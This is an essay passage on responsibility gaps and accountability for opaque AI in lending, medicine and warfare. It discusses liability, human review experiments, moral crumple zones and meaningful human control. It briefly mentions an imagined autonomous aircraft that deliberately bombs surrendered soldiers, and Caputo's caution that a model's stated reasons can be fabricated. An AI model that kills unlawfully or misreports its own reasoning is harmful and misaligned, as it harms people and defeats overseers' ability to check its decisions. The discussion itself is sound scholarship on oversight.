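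In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the army that it could choose wrong targets, and they do not control what it learns. The commander sent it out but did not choose its target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to bear responsibility. He argues that using these weapons would be wrong because a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it.

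People approved the Minab strike, but Sparrow thinks responsibility can be unclear even when a person, rather than a weapon, makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may have seconds to act on a display in which software has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the pilot kills someone because the software was wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot is responsible. The officers who approved the Minab target had a better chance than such a pilot to check what they were told, so it is fairer to blame them.

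### Responsibility for choosing the system

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think the gap cannot be closed and "deflationists" for people who think existing institutions can cope with it. Deflationists have a good reply to Matthias, which is that a person can foresee how often a system will err without foreseeing each error. The bank could not know which honest customers its fraud network would block, but tests showed that the network would block about 43,000 honest payments a month. A manager who launched it would be choosing to accept those errors and could fairly be required to defend that choice.

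In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to find or reduce its risks. The engineer could neither control nor predict the vehicle's behavior, but when it injures bystanders, the engineer is plainly to blame for being careless. A responsibility gap can therefore arise only when nobody was careless or malicious. Königs challenges those who believe in such gaps to say exactly when they arise and why the machine's autonomy excuses people.

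A responsibility gap may remain when a bank tests a model thoroughly, limits its use and monitors it, but the model still harms a customer in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. This resembles a well-tested drug with an unforeseeable side effect. Matthias himself accepts that society sometimes bears the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The remaining gap is therefore smaller than he suggests, and much of it is familiar. Königs also argues that any gaps that exist are not very worrying. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that it makes no sense to recognise a responsibility gap and be indifferent to it. His argument is about the meaning of the words and does not show how much harm a gap would do.

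*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats the decision to deploy a system as the first and most important point at which people need judgement. Its default is not to deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. Requiring this case to be made before deployment is sensible because a bank or an army usually has months to decide whether to adopt a system, while an employee may have only minutes to review an output.

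A person may also owe an answer without deserving blame. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and how he tried to drive safely, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. The account can be short, and the driver need not be able to explain the accident in detail.

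By this standard, an AI accident leaves too many people answerable rather than too few. Kiener lists software engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users, each of whom may have contributed to a self-driving car's fatal crash. Adding more people does not reduce anyone's responsibility. This fits the ordinary meaning of accountability well, since a forum begins by asking questions. But a victim's family might receive twenty sincere accounts of reasonable care and still not know who had to change anything. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* considers whether people could take responsibility for AI harm simply by saying that they do. Britain's named senior managers do something like this in advance. This is fairer than choosing a culprit afterwards, provided the person knew the terms and had the power to refuse the system.

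All these answers depend on somebody having deployed the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that some autonomous AI systems may have no human operator, so a search for a responsible owner or company could fail. Banks and armies choose their systems and can be identified, so this problem does not arise for them.

Oimann and Tollon (2024) connect part of the disagreement with a dispute, older than AI, about whether being responsible comes before being held responsible. If people are responsible only when they had the right kind of control, no institution can make blame fair by announcing a new rule. If responsibility instead depends on a society's practices of holding people to account, the society can close a responsibility gap by changing those practices.

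### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This is easier to defend than blaming someone who was not at fault, because a company that profits from a system can insure against its errors, but nobody can insure against a prison sentence.

Strict liability also reduces the need to understand the system. Suppose a £100,000 software change would prevent £300,000 of harm, and only the developer knows the change is possible. Under a rule based on fault, the developer may avoid paying because no court learns that the change was possible. Under strict liability, the developer will have to pay £300,000 if it doesn't make the change, so it has a reason to do so.

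The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies this approach to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim need not prove carelessness but must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causation that the victim shows is likely. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not have helped CK, the Austrian customer whom a phone company refused.

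Compensation works less well for refused borrowers in general, who cannot prove that they would have repaid. The Minab families face a different obstacle, because the Federal Tort Claims Act, the main American statute for suing the government over wrongful deaths, excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

Strict liability does not establish the intent that offences such as spoofing require. A grieving family can also receive compensation without learning who decided to attack and why, which Sparrow thinks they are entitled to know. A wealthy institution may treat the payments as a running cost. Because it must pay the same amount whether or not it was careful, a trial may never examine how carefully it chose and supervised its system.

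### Reliability as a substitute for explanation

A person who cannot explain an output can still defend relying on it if the system has a good enough record. Alex John London (2019) makes the best-known case for this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. He thinks medicine should put careful testing first, because patients suffer when doctors choose a less accurate system that they can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, treats this example as part of the best objection to his own demand for explanations.

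The history of medicine supports him, because treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes killed people. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. These heartbeats were known to be dangerous, so the drugs seemed sure to save lives. But in a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

Critics reply that accuracy is not enough. *Putting explainable AI in context* reports Grote and Berens's objection that relying on a system that detects correlations but not causes is dangerous and could weaken patients' trust in doctors. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against the charge that preferring it to accuracy is a "lethal prejudice". Rudin denies that people usually have to choose between interpretability and accuracy. *On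 the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on medical AI and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

London's argument depends on having a relevant track record. A bank can collect one for a fraud model within weeks, but an army has none for a campaign plan it will use once. Even a good record does not resolve a person's objection to how an institution treated them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to present their own case, plan their lives and challenge mistakes. A loan applicant, for example, could accept that the lender's model is highly accurate and still want to know which facts to correct. *“Just” Accuracy?* makes a related argument about fairness in allocating medical resources.

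### What happens when people review an accurate system

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Stefan Buijsman (2026) tries to answer London without appealing to fairness. He argues that anyone who cares only about results should usually want explanations too, because a person makes the final decision, and a more accurate system does not always lead that person to decide better.

Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were deceptive, showed them the answer from an AI system that was 86% accurate, and let them change their minds. When the system disagreed with them, people kept their first answer 72% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with the system's help, compared with 55.5% without it.

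Buijsman attributes the result to people ignoring the system, but this cannot be the whole reason. If the system was right on 86% of the reviews they saw, and they switched to its answer in 28% of disagreements whether or not it was right, their accuracy should have risen from 55.5% by about 8.5 percentage points (0.28 × (86 − 55.5)). Either they chose badly when to switch, or the system did worse than usual on those reviews.

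People also respond weakly to information about a system's accuracy. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a system was right 95% of the time and others that it was right 60% of the time. The first group agreed with it in 81% of cases and the second in 75%. This is a problem for London's argument, because a good record can guide people only if they adjust how much they rely on the system in response to it.

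An accurate system can also make reviewers less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse and spent less time on each candidate than those with a 75% accurate system. Training does not necessarily prevent this. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem that it handled badly did 23% worse than consultants without it. Among the GPT-4 users, those who had received brief training in using it did 29% worse, and those without training did 16% worse.

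*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. Showing an explanation made no significant difference. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and varied widely, so the averages do not predict how a trained bank examiner would work with a current model.

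Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations can help when an answer is hard to check without them. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. Seeing the system's route made people less likely to accept a wrong answer in hard mazes, but it made little difference in easy ones because people could already check the answer without much effort.

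The maze result suggests that a useful explanation must let people check the answer. Anyone can follow a highlighted route to see whether it reaches the exit, much as Lean can check a theorem from a formal proof. But a list of the four facts that most affected a credit score does not let anyone check whether the applicant would have defaulted. This may be why the standard explanation tools, which rank facts by influence, have done little to improve decisions.

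Later studies support explanations that make people think. Nicolas Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that supplied either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more and kept relying on it when its accuracy fell. De Jong and colleagues (2025) reduced overreliance with partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning to the reader. Such methods take the reviewer's time, so they suit loan applications better than missile defence.

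Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these problems with human review, someone who cares only about results has no reason to reject it. His reply to London therefore depends on measuring how well the people and the system perform together.

### Blame for the nearest operator

These experiments make it harder to blame a reviewer who misses an error. Someone who pays less attention after hundreds of correct outputs is doing what many people would do, and an institution can foresee this when it designs the job.

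Institutions nevertheless have a reason to blame the reviewer. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure even when they had little control over what happened, and that this protects the system and its makers. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

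One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the operators thought it was closed because of a control room light that showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots mishandled the aircraft and stalled it. Many accounts stressed the pilots' errors, but Elish points out that automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

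A later accident shows how unevenly blame can fall. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Crash investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. They also criticised how Uber managed safety and supervised its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was careless and deserved some of the blame, but no one else was charged.

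Elish's cases show that blame can fall on the nearest operator, but not how often it does. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found some experimental support when they asked people to assign blame for imagined crashes in cars that a person and a machine drove together. When both made mistakes, people blamed the human driver more than the machine. But the nearest operator does not always take the blame. Britain's regulator fined TSB's chief information officer, not the staff who ran its computers, and no published report names anyone the Pentagon has punished for Minab.

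A reviewer can fairly answer for an approval if they had the time, information and authority to refuse it. Suppose a bank gives an employee 20 seconds per alert and complains whenever the employee releases a payment that turns out to be fraudulent. The employee did approve the alert, but the manager who set the time limit has more to answer for.

### Separating the machine's answer from the final decision

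Buijsman proposes changing what opaque systems do, so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the system. He describes a system that helps doctors investigate sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, but does not determine whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to justify the diagnosis.

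His example from health insurance is closer to lending. A system scores each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees assess the rest without seeing the scores. Every refusal therefore comes from a person who can give reasons for it, and nobody needs an explanation for a paid claim.

A lender could copy this arrangement, although it would lose some of the model's accuracy on the cases sent to employees. The opaque system would still determine who had to wait for a review. If it sent applicants from one neighbourhood to employees more often, those applicants would face more delays and refusals. The employees' reasons, even if honest, might not reveal this pattern, so the lender would still need to compare outcomes between groups.

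The arrangement depends on having a decision that is safe to automate, such as paying a claim. An army could let an opaque system remove targets from a list automatically, but require people to justify every strike from evidence they had checked themselves. It could not do this with the plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to follow, because those plans are useful only if the commander acts on the machine's answer.

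### Decisions that nobody should delegate

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to letting a machine decide to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers. They argue that no set of rules can capture moral judgement, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. A soldier who kills should do so because the target poses a threat that justifies it. A machine may select the same target, but on their view it does not understand why the killing is justified.

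Sparrow has since also argued, in *Robots and respect*, that using autonomous weapons fails to show respect for the people they kill. Jenkins and Purves reject this in a response also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), arguing that these weapons do not differ in this way from others that armies already accept. Their reply is strong against an argument based on respect alone, since a soldier who fires artillery at coordinates may also know nothing about the people there.

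In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Michael Robillard rejects both the argument from responsibility gaps and the argument from the right reasons. He thinks it is incoherent to treat a weapon as making real decisions while denying that it is responsible for them. If the weapon makes no real decisions, the people who built and deployed it made the choices that matter, and the question is whether they chose carefully.

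Many governments and campaigners have discussed requiring "meaningful human control" over weapons, a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, say that such control requires people to understand how a system makes decisions and to be able to intervene effectively. They would let AI act alone in routine tasks, require supervision for riskier ones, and leave the final decision to people in the most dangerous, including the use of autonomous weapons. They acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition.

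A commander who follows a plan they do not understand would meet the demand for a human final decision but not the demand for understanding. A ban that covers only machines acting alone would permit this practice, which Hill and Blair recommend. A stricter ban, on killing for reasons that no person has examined, would forbid it. More people might die under the stricter ban if the machine's judgement were better. Its supporters can reply that an army rarely has enough evidence to know this, and that a mistaken killing cannot be undone.

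### Whether human officials are easier to understand

Demanding explanations from machines may be unfair if people cannot explain themselves either. In *I, Black Box* (2019), Molly Kovite, a lawyer in the US Army Reserve, supports this objection with experiments on introspection. In one, students memorised pairs of words. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to answer "Tide" when asked to name a laundry detergent. When asked why, they mentioned the box or their mother's choice, but never the word pairs.

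In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the researcher secretly swapped the photographs and showed them the face they had rejected. They noticed only 25% of the time, and otherwise readily explained a choice they had not made.

Kovite applies this to war. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. He later said that five missiles seemed too few, the warning system was new and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but he also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut". Kovite suspects that the feeling mattered more than the reasons. She also describes the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, during which a member of the aircrew asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The soldier on the ground assumed the answer when he replied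 that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people were hostile.

The comparison holds for explanations that people and machines give of their own thinking, because both can name the wrong cause, however sincerely or fluently. It is weaker for serious decisions, because the experiments involved trivial choices and influences that the researchers had hidden. Kovite notes that people are better at recognising an influence that is obvious and plausible. Petrov's reasons were also good whether or not they were what moved him, because other officers could check how many missiles the system had reported and whether radar had detected them.

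Machines also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. Buijsman mentions a Tesla that mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light. People have a rough idea of when a tired or frightened colleague will err, but they lack that experience with a new model. A faulty model can also affect every applicant to a bank, whereas one biased loan officer affects only some. And an official who gives a false reason can lose their job, which encourages other officials to be careful.

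Nicholas Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI systems could become easier to examine than officials. Interpretability tools might one day show whether a model seriously considered an objection from the public, which nobody can observe directly in an official's mind. Other AI systems could also audit every decision, while human supervisors can check only a sample.

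Caputo admits that such tools are still limited and that a model's stated reasons can be fabricated, so he would check those reasons against the documents in the case and the model's behaviour in similar cases. He would also monitor the human reviewers, because an official who never rejects the model's recommendation, or approves cases faster than anyone could read them, is probably not reviewing them. A bank could start doing this before interpretability tools improve.

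Caputo's larger claim is that public bodies could use more capable AI without becoming harder to oversee, provided auditing becomes cheaper relative to the complexity of the systems it covers. If the cost of auditing instead rises in step with complexity, he says, his proposal fails and the audits become another layer of paperwork.
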